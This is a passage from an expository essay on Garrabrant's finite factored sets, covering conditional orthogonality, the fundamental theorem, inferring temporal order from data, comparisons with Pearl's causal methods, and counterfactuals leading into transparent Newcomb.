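- third digit: Yosef's first choice, Zoe's rule and Yosef's rule.

Each history contains the one before it, so the digits' order in time matches the order in which the players choose them. In this model, Yosef as a whole corresponds to a pair of factors. If we treat only his rule for the third digit as the agent and count his first digit as part of the environment, we get a multiplicative subagent of Yosef as a whole. Whenever one frame is a multiplicative subagent of another, we can build a three-factor model like this.

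Garrabrant concludes that factored sets capture a meaningful notion of time, whereas Cartesian frames mostly fail to. The example partly supports this. We had to supply the sequence of moments for the frame, but not here. We did, however, supply the rules by which Zoe and Yosef respond to each other. If we had factored the eight numbers by their digits instead, all three digits would have been orthogonal, and none would have come before another.

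## Conditional orthogonality and inferring time from probabilities

So far, we have chosen the factors first and derived the order of time from them. Garrabrant also wants to do the reverse and learn about the factors from statistics. Factors vary independently, so if the histories of two questions share no factor, their answers should be statistically independent. We can also see from data how answers become dependent or independent as we learn more. To use this information, we need to extend the definitions to cases where we already know that an element lies in a particular part of the set.

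### How conditioning entangles factors

Garrabrant and colleagues use an example with two coins to show why the definition of history needs an extra condition. Suppose we toss both coins and take their results as the factors. We can't learn anything about one result from the other. If we then learn that the coins match, only two of the four combinations remain, HH and TT, and we can infer either result from the other.

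Let E be the event that we have learned about. We can't always define the history of X given E as the smallest set of factors that settles X for every element of E, because there may be no smallest set. Suppose E is the event that the coins match. The first coin's result is then settled by the set containing only the first coin, and also by the set containing only the second. These sets have nothing in common, so neither is the smallest. For the whole set, we ruled this out by taking some factor values from one element and the rest from another. That argument fails here because combining HH and TT in this way gives HT, which isn't in E.

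Garrabrant therefore says that a set C of factors generates X given E if it meets two conditions:

- the values of the factors in C settle X for every element of E;
- for any s and t in E, the element that agrees with s on the factors in C and with t on all other factors is also in E.

The second condition says that E is a rectangle. In a table whose rows are the combinations of values from C and whose columns are those of the remaining factors, E consists of the cells where certain rows meet certain columns. HH and TT form a diagonal, so neither coin meets the condition alone. Both coins together meet it because no factors remain, so the table has only one column. The history of X given E, written h(X|E), is the smallest set of factors that generates X given E, and with the rectangle condition it always exists. Given that the coins match, the first coin's history therefore contains both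 coins.

Consequently, a set of factors that generates a result can stop generating it when another factor is added. Suppose there is a third coin, and we still know only that the first two match. The third coin generates its own result, but the third and first coins together don't, because that set includes the first coin without the second, and the match makes those two dependent.

X and Y are orthogonal given E if h(X|E) and h(Y|E) share no factor. They are orthogonal given a partition Z if they are orthogonal given each part of Z. The two coins are orthogonal, but they are not orthogonal given the partition into matching and non-matching outcomes.

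Conditioning can also distinguish direct from indirect influence. Suppose that A influences B and B influences C, with one factor behind each. A and C are not orthogonal, since A's factor is in both histories. Once we know B, C depends only on its own factor, so A and C are orthogonal given B. If we add a direct arrow from A to C, C still depends on A's factor even when we know B. The unconditional histories are the same in both graphs, so we need conditional ones to tell the graphs apart. Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, points out that the conditional independences show which nodes have an arrow between them and the ancestor relation shows which way each arrow points, so together they determine the whole graph.

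Garrabrant proves that conditional orthogonality obeys rules similar to those for conditional independence. One of them, composition, will matter below: if X is orthogonal to Y and to W, then it is orthogonal to Y and W taken together, because the history of the combined question is the union of the histories of Y and W. Statistical independence doesn't always obey this rule.

### The fundamental theorem

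A probability distribution on a factored set must treat the factors as independent. The probability of an element is the product, over all the factors, of the probability of the part it lies in. The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets says that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if every such distribution P satisfies

P(x ∩ z) × P(y ∩ z) = P(x ∩ y ∩ z) × P(z)

for all parts x of X, y of Y and z of Z. When P(z) is above zero, this is the usual definition of conditional independence.

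Garrabrant's proof turns events into polynomials. For the two coins, let a₀ and a₁ stand for heads and tails on the first, and b₀ and b₁ for heads and tails on the second. The polynomial for an event has one term for each of its elements:

- "The first coin is heads" becomes a₀b₀ + a₀b₁, which equals a₀(b₀ + b₁).
- "The coins match" becomes a₀b₀ + a₁b₁, which we can't break into simpler polynomials.

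Only the first event is a rectangle with respect to the two coins. In general, a polynomial breaks up this way exactly when its event is a rectangle for some division of the factors into two groups. Replacing every letter with its probability gives the probability of the event.

Write Q(E) for the polynomial of E. The central lemma says that X and Y are orthogonal given Z exactly when

Q(x ∩ z) × Q(y ∩ z) = Q(x ∩ y ∩ z) × Q(z)

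for all x, y and z. One direction of the theorem follows at once, because two equal polynomials remain equal when we put in probabilities.

For the other direction, suppose the equation between probabilities holds for every product distribution. It then holds for any positive numbers substituted for the letters, since we can rescale them to make probabilities. A polynomial that is zero for all positive inputs is the zero polynomial, so the two sides are the same polynomial. By the lemma, X and Y are then orthogonal given Z.

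The lemma relies on the fact that polynomials, like whole numbers, factor uniquely into primes. Each prime piece of Q(z) corresponds to a block of factors that become linked when we condition on z. If the equation holds, the piece divides Q(x ∩ z) × Q(y ∩ z) for every x and y. Since it is prime, it must divide Q(x ∩ z) for every x or Q(y ∩ z) for every y. Once we know z, the factors in that block don't affect X in the first case, or Y in the second. No factor in the block therefore belongs to both histories.

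The theorem concerns all product distributions, but an observer has data from only one. A single distribution can make two questions independent by numerical accident, even though their histories overlap. To infer orthogonality from data, we therefore have to assume that the independences we find are not accidents. Garrabrant describes a distribution without such accidents as "in general position". Pearl's method needs a similar assumption, called faithfulness.

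### An order from four probabilities

Suppose that the first bit of a two-bit string is 1 with probability 0.3 and that, independently, the second bit differs from the first with probability 0.1. The four strings have these probabilities:

| String | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

Now suppose that an observer has only this table. She can calculate that the second bit is 1 with probability 0.34 and that the bits are equal with probability 0.9. She can then test each pair of questions:

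- The first bit is 1 and the bits are equal with probability 0.27, which is 0.3 × 0.9. The first bit and "equal?" are independent.
- The second bit is 1 and the bits are equal with probability 0.27, but 0.34 × 0.9 is 0.306. The second bit and "equal?" are dependent.
- Both bits are 1 with probability 0.27, but 0.3 × 0.34 is 0.102. The two bits are dependent.

She treats the independence of the first bit and "equal?" as an orthogonality. She can then use this, and the fact that the answer to "equal?" is uncertain, to prove that the first bit is strictly before the second in every model that fits.

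A model of the observable worlds can contain structure that nobody observes. In a comment on his talk, Garrabrant illustrates this with a biased coin that determines whether we roll a six-sided or a ten-sided die. There are 16 observable outcomes. The natural model has three factors and 2 × 6 × 10 = 120 elements, because each element also includes what the other die would have shown. The observer's conclusion must also hold in models with such hidden structure.

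Take any model that fits, and let H₁, H₂ and H₌ be the histories of the first bit, the second bit and "equal?".

1. The second bit and "equal?" together settle the first bit. So H₁ is contained in the union of H₂ and H₌. It has to be the union, because the history of two questions taken together includes every factor that either of them needs.
2. The first bit is orthogonal to "equal?", so H₁ and H₌ have no factor in common. Every factor in H₁ must therefore be in H₂.
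3. The two bits together settle "equal?", so H₌ is contained in the union of H₁ and H₂. Again H₁ can't contribute anything, so H₌ is also contained in H₂.
4. "Equal?" can have either answer, so H₌ contains at least one factor. That factor is in H₂ but not in H₁.

H₁ is therefore contained in H₂, and H₂ has at least one further factor. (Newcomb's problem has a similar form, with the accuracy partition in place of "equal?".)

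We can use the same numbers to infer a direction of time for the reversible machine with cells P and Q, where each step flips Q if P is 1. Without probabilities, the starting values and the final values are equally good factors. But if P and Q start at 1 independently, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, then after one step P and the new value of Q have the same joint probabilities as the two bits in the table, so they are correlated. Only the starting values are independent, which is a reason to prefer them as factors. Garrabrant uses the machine to make this point, and adds that the asymmetry disappears if all the starting probabilities are one half.

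A second example in Garrabrant's paper extends the order to a third bit. In the new data, the third bit is independent of the first, and of whether the first two are equal, given the second. Without conditioning on the second bit, the third is correlated with both, and the second bit doesn't determine the third. Garrabrant proves that the first bit is strictly before the second, and the second strictly before the third, in every model that fits the data.

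This proof depends on entanglement, because conditioning on the second bit ties together all the factors in its history. Any question's history given the second bit therefore contains either all of these factors or none. The first bit's history given the second contains them all. The third bit is orthogonal to the first given the second, so its history given the second contains none of them. These factors can therefore affect the third bit only through the second bit's value. They do affect it, since the first and third bits are correlated, so any factor that can change the second bit can also change the third. The third bit also depends on at least one further factor, because the second bit doesn't fully determine it.

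Garrabrant's model for this example has a third factor with three values. One sets the third bit to 0, one sets it to 1, and one makes it copy the second bit. The model has twelve elements for eight observable strings.

### How this differs from Pearl's method

Pearl's method looks for graphs that would imply exactly the independences found among the listed variables. If the list contains only the two bits, the method finds a correlation but can't determine the arrow's direction. If the list contains the first bit and "equal?", the method finds no link between them.

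If we put all three on the list, Pearl's method finds the right answer. The first bit and "equal?" are independent and each is correlated with the second bit, which is the standard evidence for two arrows pointing into the second bit. Garrabrant's method has the advantage of considering every partition, so nobody has to think of adding "equal?". His own illustration is Pearl's example of smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer. He asks what would happen if we had instead started with one variable for the total amount of harmful material in the body and another for the ratio of tar to cancer. The data alone don't show which pair of variables to use, but the choice affects which graph we infer.

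The gas example showed why adding every partition to Pearl's list wouldn't work. Garrabrant and colleagues give a proof that we can apply to the particle energies, the temperature and a thermometer reading equal to the temperature plus some random error:

- Given the temperature, the energies tell us nothing more about the reading.
- Given the energies, the temperature tells us nothing more about the reading, because we already know the temperature.
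- The reading is still correlated with the energies and the temperature.

In a causal graph, the first two facts would imply that the reading is independent of the energies and temperature taken together. This contradicts the third fact, so no graph matches all three. Garrabrant and his co-authors add that D-separation, which extends Pearl's test to nodes that are functions of their parents, does not cover this case either.

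A factored set avoids this difficulty if its factors are the particle energies and the thermometer's error. Given the energies, the temperature has only one possible value, so its history is empty and disjoint from the history of the reading. Given the temperature, the reading depends only on the error and the history of the energies contains only energies, so these histories are also disjoint. Both conditional independences follow from the definitions.

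### What happens with a fair coin

Now let the first bit be fair, with everything else as before. The probabilities become:

| String | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The second bit is now fair too. The probability that it is 1 and differs from the first is 0.05, which is 0.5 × 0.1, so "equal?" is independent of the second bit as well as the first. The two bits are still correlated.

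The observer can apply the earlier proof in both directions. Since "equal?" is orthogonal to the first bit, the first bit is strictly before the second, but since "equal?" is also orthogonal to the second bit, the second is strictly before the first. These conclusions contradict each other, so no model fits. Composition gives the same result more quickly. If "equal?" were orthogonal to each bit, it would be orthogonal to the two bits together. But the two bits determine "equal?", so its answer would have to be certain.

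The original factored set, with the first bit and "equal?" as factors, still produces these probabilities. But under that factorization, "equal?" and the second bit are independent only by accident, and the inference assumes that independence is never accidental.

Garrabrant's paper mentions a more symmetrical case, in which four elements each have probability 1/4. The elements can be split into two pairs in three ways, and any two of these splits are independent. But any two together determine the third, so composition fails again. He regards this as a major obstacle to applying factored sets to probabilities over logical statements, where he expects roughly uniform distributions like this one to be common.

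In the comments beneath Garrabrant's talk, cousin_it showed that the problem is not limited to fair coins. If two yes-or-no questions each have a one-half probability of a yes, then whether their answers match is independent of each answer, however strongly the two are correlated. His example is whether a person is above the median height and whether they are above the median age, where it would make no sense to conclude that height comes before age.

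Garrabrant replied that one shouldn't use probabilities of one half in this framework without a specific reason, and that Pearl's method also assumes probabilities in general position. The comparison is fair, but the assumption is more demanding here. Someone who applies Pearl's method to height and age alone finds one correlation, which a graph can represent. Garrabrant's method covers every partition, so it must account for every coincidence among them, and splitting at the median creates coincidences by design.

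The inference is also difficult when variables are almost independent. If the first bit is 1 with probability 0.49, the second bit and "equal?" are no longer exactly independent, so the inference works in principle. But the second bit is 1 and different from the first with probability 0.051, instead of the 0.0492 that independence would give. An observer would need tens of thousands of strings to distinguish this difference from chance.

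Garrabrant suggested adding symmetries to a factored set, such as swapping the two sides of a fair coin or two coins with the same bias. These would be a second source of independence, which he wanted to keep separate from orthogonality. He called this "an awesome research direction", but it would need a new fundamental theorem. Another commenter, michaelcohen, compared the problem to one in linear algebra. When two eigenvectors of a matrix have the same eigenvalue, the matrix determines only the plane that contains them, not a particular pair of directions. Perhaps a uniform distribution similarly fails to determine a particular factorization. Garrabrant thought the comparison might be useful.

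### Objections in the comments

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano restated the framework by starting from a causal graph in which each node is a function of its parents and its own noise. A factored set keeps the independent noise variables and lets the observations be any function of them, without a graph. Christiano considered the contrast between factored sets and lists of variables mostly a distraction, and saw dropping the graph and allowing deterministic relations as the substantive changes.

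Garrabrant agreed that this might be a good way to introduce the subject to people who already know Pearl's work. But he thought graphs were no longer useful when working inside the framework, partly because he was interested in applications other than inference from data. Christiano's restatement still shows that the starting point is less unusual than it looks, since structural causal models already have independent background variables.

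Another researcher, Koen Holtman, thought the name "finite factored sets" drew attention to the step of splitting the world into separate observables. Different splits can lead to very different causal graphs, which the usual accounts of Pearl's method don't emphasise. He questioned whether the name should highlight that step, since Garrabrant also spends a lot of effort on the counterpart of a graph's arrows.

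The commenter passinglunatic asked why anyone should suppose that observations come from a hidden family of independent variables. Garrabrant replied by asking whether this was any less natural than the corresponding assumption for causal graphs. That reply will satisfy someone who already accepts Pearl's approach, but it doesn't give anyone else an independent reason to expect such factors.

cousin_it also argued that the inference needs a lucky coincidence to get started. Whether someone has a car on Monday presumably comes before whether they have one on Tuesday. But if people without cars are more likely to get one overnight than owners are to lose theirs, the chance of a change depends on Monday's answer. "Equal?" is then not independent of Monday's answer, and the proof can't begin. He wanted to know which real cases have the right coincidence and not the wrong one.

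Garrabrant replied that he claims only that X is before Y if X is orthogonal to whether X and Y are equal. X can also be before Y without this orthogonality. He added that "general position" is always relative to a type of model, such as graphs, factored sets or factored sets with symmetries. This answers the logical point but leaves open how often real data will contain independences that the method can use. Neither the paper nor the talk tests the method on real data.

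When cousin_it asked what a scientist could conclude from inferring that X is "before" Y, Garrabrant wrote, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign." He then offered some possible answers. One is that someone reasoning about the situation is more likely to know X without knowing Y than the reverse. Another is that if we could describe the situation with a causal graph that has no accidental independences, and X and Y were both nodes in it, there would be a path of arrows from X to Y. These conclusions are useful but weaker than saying that X happened first.

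### Can a computer do the inference?

The general problem is to decide, from a list of orthogonalities and non-orthogonalities, whether one partition is before another in every model that fits the list. In 2021, Garrabrant didn't know whether this problem is decidable, meaning whether some program would always give the right answer in finite time.

If the order doesn't follow, a program that checks larger and larger models will eventually find a counterexample. If the order does follow, the search will never end, because there is always a larger model to check. A known limit on the size of the models that need checking would let it end. Garrabrant points out that some limit must exist for any given set of observable worlds, because models can differ in only finitely many ways that matter to the question, but he had no way to calculate it. One could also search for proofs like the one for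 two bits, though he didn't know whether this could be done efficiently.

He suggests that we might sometimes not need any independences. Suppose ten two-valued factors determine which of 100 worlds occurs. Ten numbers fix the probabilities of all the factors, but specifying an arbitrary distribution over 100 worlds takes 99. Such a model can therefore produce only a tiny and distinctive subset of the possible distributions, and we might be able to infer the model from the data even if no two questions about the worlds were independent.

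### Beyond finite sets

The fundamental theorem fails for some infinite sets if we keep the definitions as they are. Garrabrant's example is an infinite sequence of coin tosses, with one factor for each toss. Let X be the question of whether every coin lands heads, and Y whether every coin lands tails. Each answer depends on every toss, so X and Y shouldn't count as orthogonal. But no product distribution gives both events a positive probability, because all heads has positive probability only if the chance of tails shrinks quickly along the sequence, and then all tails has probability zero. At least one of the two questions therefore has an answer with probability 1, which makes X and Y independent in every product distribution. Garrabrant conjectured that the theorem still holds if there are only finitely many factors, even when each has infinitely many values.

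One response is to restrict which questions are allowed. *Countably Factored Spaces*, by the forum contributor Diffractor (2021), works with compact metrizable spaces, a well-behaved class of spaces with a notion of distance, and allows countably many factors. Only partitions that respect the structure of the space count as questions, and one can condition only on closed sets. For infinite strings of bits, a yes-or-no question is allowed only if finitely many bits always settle it. This excludes "Are all the bits 0?" and "Are there finitely many 1s?", the second of which had no smallest set of factors to settle it.

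With this restriction, history, orthogonality and "before" work much as they do in the finite case. Diffractor proved that orthogonality implies independence but couldn't prove the converse. *Countably Factored Spaces* also reports that Daniel Filan had independently extended all the results, including both directions of the theorem, to countable sets, with essential help from another forum contributor, TurnTrout. A countable set can have only finitely many factors, so Filan's extension doesn't cover the infinite sequence of tosses. A commenter welcomed Diffractor's version because infinitely many factors allow for something like continuous time.

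Matthias Mayer instead keeps the awkward questions and ignores events of probability zero. The main difficulty is conditioning on a variable with a continuous range, because each of its values may have probability zero. In the finite case, we can check whether each part of Z is a rectangle. In October 2023, Mayer posted a counterexample for the more general setting, and the following month he posted a fundamental theorem for that setting. His later paper uses a counterexample to prove that checking the parts for rectangles is no longer a reliable test there.

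*Factored Space Models* (2024) returns to the finite case. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the fundamental theorem in the language of random variables, and derive from it the standard result that Pearl's d-separation test identifies exactly the independences that a causal graph implies. The fundamental theorem also covers variables that are functions of the nodes, such as the sum of two of them.

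*A Theory of Structural Independence*, which Mayer revised in April 2025 and posted to the forum that July, removes the restriction to finite sets and allows any number of independent background variables with any range of values. Mayer first fixes a reference distribution, which determines which events have probability zero. He then defines the history of X given Z, for all values of Z at once, as a set of background variables whose membership can depend on the outcome. He proves that the histories of X and Y given Z are disjoint with probability 1 if and only if X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that keeps the background variables independent and gives probability zero to every event that has probability zero under the reference distribution.

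This theorem resolves both problems with infinite strings. By Kolmogorov's zero-one law, the answer to "Are there finitely many 1s?" is certain in any product distribution, so the question's history is empty. The answer to at least one of "all heads?" and "all tails?" is also certain, so that question has an empty history and the two are orthogonal after all. Garrabrant had already wondered whether the right definition might make the question about finitely many 1s orthogonal to itself.

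Mayer's paper also uses the criterion to find a causal direction in what he calls a toy setting. He gives a simple case where continuous variables would be useful. If the points on a graph lie almost exactly along the diagonal, one might want to infer a further variable that isn't in the data.

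## Counterfactuals: when "what if" has a definite answer

An observer who has worked out that the first bit comes before the second may still not know what the string would have been if one bit had been different. Claims like this, about what would have happened, are called counterfactuals. Causal decision theory depends on them, and Stalnaker's version includes one in its formula.

### Surgery on a world

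The chimera function, which appeared briefly in the argument that every question has a history, builds one element of a factored set out of others. For a set C of factors and two elements s and t, χ_C(s, t) is the element that agrees with s on every factor in C and with t on every other factor. (In the general version, each factor can take its value from a different element.)

Garrabrant interprets this as surgery on t, which replaces t's values for the factors in C with those of s. Take the two-bit strings again, with the first bit and "equal?" as factors, and operate on 00. If we take the first bit from 10 and leave "equal?" alone, the new string starts with 1 and its bits are still equal:

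χ_{first bit}(10, 00) = 11

The donor, 10, contributes only its first bit, so using 11 as the donor would give the same result. The second bit also changes, because it comes after the first. This is the right answer if one coin chose the first bit and another decided whether the second would match it. If the factors were the first bit and the second bit, the same surgery would give 10.

A second surgery on the same factors overwrites the first, and surgeries on different factors give the same result in either order. Surgery never changes the answer to a question whose history contains none of the altered factors.

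### When the question lacks detail

Suppose we ask instead what would have happened if the second bit of 00 had been 1. The second bit's history contains both factors, so there are two ways to flip it. Changing the first bit gives 11, while changing "equal?" gives 01. Each changes a single factor, and the question doesn't specify which one to change.

Garrabrant calls a partition X counterfactable if X = ⋁(h(X)). Here ⋁(h(X)) is the common refinement of X's history, the partition that groups two elements together only if they agree on every factor in that history. A counterfactable partition therefore carries all the information in its history. The first bit is counterfactable because its history contains only itself. The second bit is not, because the common refinement of its history separates all four strings and the second bit has only two parts.

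This condition is demanding. Each set of factors has one common refinement, so a factored set with n factors has exactly 2ⁿ counterfactable partitions. For the two-bit strings, that is four out of fifteen. In the Game of Life, with the starting cells as factors, we can ask what would have happened if a cell that was dead after one step had been alive. Away from the edge of the board, the cell's state depends on nine starting cells. Of their 512 possible patterns, 140 make the cell alive, and these don't all have the same effect on its neighbours, so the question has no single answer.

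Often we don't need to choose among the possibilities, because they all lead to the same result in the respects that matter. Let W be a partition that records whatever we care about. X is counterfactable relative to W if

⋁(h(X)) ⊥ W | X

In words, once we know X, the rest of the information in its history has no bearing on W.

In the earlier example with a third bit, suppose that the third factor makes the third bit copy the second, and that the string is 000. We can make the second bit 1 by changing the first bit, which gives 111, or by changing "equal?", which gives 011. Both changes make the third bit 1, so the ambiguity is harmless for someone who wins a prize when that bit is 1, but someone whose prize depends on the first bit needs to know which change we mean.

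The ambiguity has also caused trouble in medicine. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein et al., 2017) describes experiments that used diets to raise or lower patients' total cholesterol. Higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease in some experiments and increased it in others. The total includes LDL, which is bad for the heart, and HDL, which is good for it, and a diet can raise the total by raising either. If we treat the LDL and HDL levels as factors, total cholesterol isn't counterfactable relative to heart disease, because the same total can carry different risks. It is counterfactable relative to the reading of a machine that measures only the total.

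### Pearl's interventions

Pearl answers "what if" questions by intervening on a causal graph. To set a variable, we cut the arrows that lead into it, give it the value we want and work out the effects on the variables downstream. In a graph with an arrow from the first bit to the second, setting the second bit to 1 does not change the first, so 00 becomes 01. Pearl's method therefore gives a definite answer where the factored set allows two.

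It does so by adding a possibility that the two-factor model lacks, that the second bit is 1 regardless of the first. In the two-factor model, the second bit always either copies or reverses the first. The difference shows up if we then change the first bit. If we turned 00 into 01 by changing "equal?", the bits must still differ, so changing the first bit gives 10. If we used Pearl's intervention to get 01, the second bit is fixed at 1, so changing the first bit gives 11.

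Researchers who use Pearl's methods have also noticed the problem with total cholesterol. In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) apply Spirtes and Scheines's term "ambiguous intervention" to setting the total without fixing its parts. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) explains that this ambiguity does no harm if any two changes to the detailed variables that change the coarse variable in the same way also have the same effects on the other coarse variables. This condition is close to relative counterfactability, though the paper expresses doubt that the variables in everyday causal talk often meet any such condition.

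*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) instead requires the modeller to state how an intervention on a coarse variable is carried out on the detailed variables. If doctors only prescribe diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, a model that uses total cholesterol may be accurate enough. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) aims to remove the need for a condition of this kind, and uses cholesterol as an example where the condition fails.

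### Nearest worlds

Lewis and Stalnaker's analysis of counterfactuals requires neither factors nor a graph. Schwarz's *Unspecific antecedents* states that, on this analysis, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if, among the worlds where A is true, C is true in all those most similar to the actual world. In practice, people seem to imagine going back to shortly before A, making A true and letting events unfold again under the laws of nature.

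If we rewind to just before the second bit of 00 appears, we keep the first bit, so the nearest world is 01. If we measure similarity by the number of factors that change, 01 and 11 tie. The analysis then counts a claim as true only if it holds in both worlds. One such claim is that the third bit would have been 1 if it was copying the second. Relative counterfactability treats the prize for the third bit in the same way.

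For someone who starts from 00, the three approaches give these answers:

| | Surgery on factors | Pearl's intervention | Nearest worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the first bit had been 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| If the second bit had been 1 | 01 or 11 | 01 | 01, if we keep the first bit |

All three agree in the first row because each can hold the second coin's result fixed while the first bit changes. But to get an answer, we have to supply a factorization for surgery, a list of variables and the arrows between them for Pearl's method, and a standard of similarity for Lewis's.

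These requirements are substantial. Schwarz discusses Jonathan Bennett's example, "if the German army had reached Moscow on 15 August 1941". The army was far away that morning and had only a minute chance of getting there by quantum tunnelling. If we rewind no further than that morning, we must conclude that the soldiers would have been baffled by their arrival. We need an earlier starting point, but the sentence doesn't specify one. Schwarz adds that interventionist accounts like Pearl's are simple and clear only once we have found the right causal model.

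Philosophers also disagree about how A comes true in a deterministic world. Lewis allows a small "miracle", a local violation of the laws, while others prefer a world whose entire past is different. Surgery on the Game of Life follows the second approach. Every element of the set is a lawful run of the game, so we can change a later cell only by changing the starting board.

### Choosing a more specific event

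In a November 2022 post, Garrabrant compares an event that isn't counterfactable to an image with fewer pixels than the monitor that displays it, so there is no single best way to fill in the missing detail. An agent might know what would happen if it did X and if it did Y, and still be confused about what would happen if it did "X or Y".

He proposes replacing the event E with a more specific event E′ inside E that is counterfactable and no later than E. We then perform surgery to make E′ true. Because E′ can't be later than E, it can add detail only about the factors in E's history, so we can't specify everything about the world.

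Evidential and causal reasoning then become two ways of choosing E′. The evidential method picks one at random, according to its probability given E. In the earlier table, 11 had probability 0.27 and 01 had 0.07. Applied to the question of what would have happened if the second bit of 00 had been 1, the evidential method gives 11 with a probability of about 79 per cent and 01 with about 21 per cent.

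The causal method starts from one of Pearl's graphs and gives each node a factor whose values are rules for setting the node's value from its parents' values. It takes E′ to be the event that the second bit's rule is "always 1", which gives 01. If E is already counterfactable, both methods give the same probabilities as direct surgery for everything we care about.

Perhaps the two methods answer different questions. One is what we could infer about the first bit if we learned that the second is 1, and the other is what would happen if somebody set the second bit to 1. In *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, Fernandes draws a similar distinction and argues that standard Lewisian accounts run into trouble because they use one relation for both control and evidential reasoning.

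Garrabrant thinks both methods are wrong as general answers. Someone playing a prisoner's dilemma against a person with a similar psychology shares only part of their reasoning with the other player, so the answer to "What if I defected?" depends on whether we change the shared part or the rest. He thinks finding the right E′ requires looking at how the agent reaches its decision, but he gives no procedure for doing so.

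### Does this explain which counterfactuals feel clear?

Garrabrant claims that counterfactability explains why some counterfactuals seem clear and others don't. A counterfactual is sometimes unclear because the partition contains too little detail to determine all the effects of the change. Total cholesterol is a good example. Schwarz takes another from the philosopher Alan Hájek: "If Bob had wine, his medication would cause a severe reaction" sounds true until someone mentions de-alcoholised wine.

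The second bit is a harder case for the claim. If we told someone about the two coins and asked what would have happened if the second bit had been 1, I expect they would readily answer 01, keeping the first toss because it had already happened. The question feels clear even though the second bit isn't counterfactable. Garrabrant could reply that people silently substitute a more specific event. That seems plausible, but then the question's clarity depends on how they choose the substitute, which the definition of counterfactability doesn't specify.

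A commenter on the 2022 post raised a problem of scale. Suppose we ask what would have happened if there had been a snowstorm in Vermont last night. We can't keep the previous day's weather exactly as it was, because that weather didn't produce a storm. The causal history of almost any event on Earth includes most of what happened on the planet beforehand, so a counterfactable event might have to describe nearly the whole state of the world at some moment.

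Garrabrant accepted much of this, but replied that we can condition on what has already happened, which makes the remaining histories much smaller. He added that we can also use a coarser model of the world, or treat counterfactability as a matter of degree. These options make the idea more usable, but we have to decide what to condition on and which details to omit.

The factorization matters even more. With the second bit and "equal?" as factors, the second bit is counterfactable and the first isn't. In a more familiar example from Garrabrant, we ask what a blue 0 would have looked like if it had been a 1. If the factors are number and colour, the answer is a blue 1. If they are number and "grue or bleen?", we have to keep the symbol bleen, which makes it a green 1. Almost everyone would choose the blue 1. But if we prefer number and colour as the factors because of that intuition, we can't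 then use those factors to explain it.

### What could justify a factorization?

Statistics offer one independent reason. In the two-bit example, the first bit and "equal?" are statistically independent in the data. If we treat this as an orthogonality, no factor in the first bit's history can affect "equal?". Changing the first bit of 00 must then give 11 in every model that fits, including models with hidden factors.

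The answer depends on that "if", however. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a factored set from a causal graph by giving each node a separate factor for each combination of its parents' values. For the two bits, this produces three factors: the first bit, the second bit's response to a 0, and its response to a 1. Suppose the response to a 0 is 1 with probability 0.1, and the response to a 1 is 1 with probability 0.9. The four strings then have the same probabilities as before. But observing 00 reveals only the response to a 0, not the response to a 1, so if the first bit had been 1, the string would have been 11 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1.

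The two models thus match on all the data but differ on what would have happened. We couldn't tell them apart by experiment either, because both predict 11 nine times out of ten if we repeatedly set the first bit to 1 in new trials. The assumption that independence is never accidental does rule out the second model, in which the first bit and "equal?" are independent only because the two responses happen to be equally reliable.

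Other researchers have found similar limits. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) describes a two-variable example by Frederick Eberhardt in which even interventions don't determine the right choice of variables. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) warns that data may single out a causal model that still gives wrong predictions about interventions. It argues that perhaps no causal graph is adequate for total cholesterol and heart disease. The two are correlated, so the graph needs an arrow between them, but neither direction gives the right results.

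Knowing the mechanism can sometimes settle which factors to use. If one other coin, whose result didn't depend on the first coin, decided whether the bits matched, we should use the first bit and "equal?" as the factors. If there were two other coins, one for each possible first bit, we should use three factors. We need the same kind of knowledge about the predictor and the agent to answer "What if I had taken both boxes?"

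## What it takes to observe something: transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging

The transparent Newcomb problem differs from the original in that the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it forecast that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the problem to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) and report that most people think the rational choice is to take both boxes. In this version, evidential decision theory recommends taking both, as causal decision theory does, because an agent that has seen the million gets no further evidence about it from its own choice.

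Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a related problem. Omega, an honest being that can predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The agent first hears of this arrangement when Omega tells it that the coin has landed tails and asks for the money, so it had no chance to bind itself in advance. It will never meet Omega again. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands tails in nearly all parallel universes, so the agent can't console itself with the thought that a copy of it in one of them is collecting the $10,000.

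*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses transparent Newcomb to illustrate how an agent should update its beliefs from its observations. Garrabrant starts with the earlier question of whether the agent has observed anything at all.

### When an agent can safely assume something

Let A be a partition whose parts are the agent's options, let E be an event, and let W be a partition that records everything the agent cares about. Garrabrant says that A observes E with respect to W if two conditions hold:

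- No influence: A is orthogonal to whether E holds.
- No stakes: A is orthogonal to W given that E fails.

The names of the conditions are not Garrabrant's. E doesn't have to be true for A to observe it. The definition means that A "can safely assume" E, because A's choice can't affect whether E holds and, if E fails, makes no difference to anything A cares about. The definition is in the last part of Garrabrant's paper, which he warns is much more speculative than the rest.

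We can use expected utility to show why the assumption is safe. For any option a,

EU(a) = P(E | a) × EU(a, given E) + P(not E | a) × EU(a, given not E)

By the fundamental theorem, orthogonal partitions are independent. If there is no influence, P(E | a) is therefore the same for every option. If there are no stakes, so is the expected utility when E fails. The difference between two options a and b is then

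EU(a) − EU(b) = P(E) × [EU(a, given E) − EU(b, given E)]

An agent that ignores the worlds without E will therefore rank its options in the same order as one that considers those worlds. If either condition fails, the two rankings may differ.

### Three small factored sets

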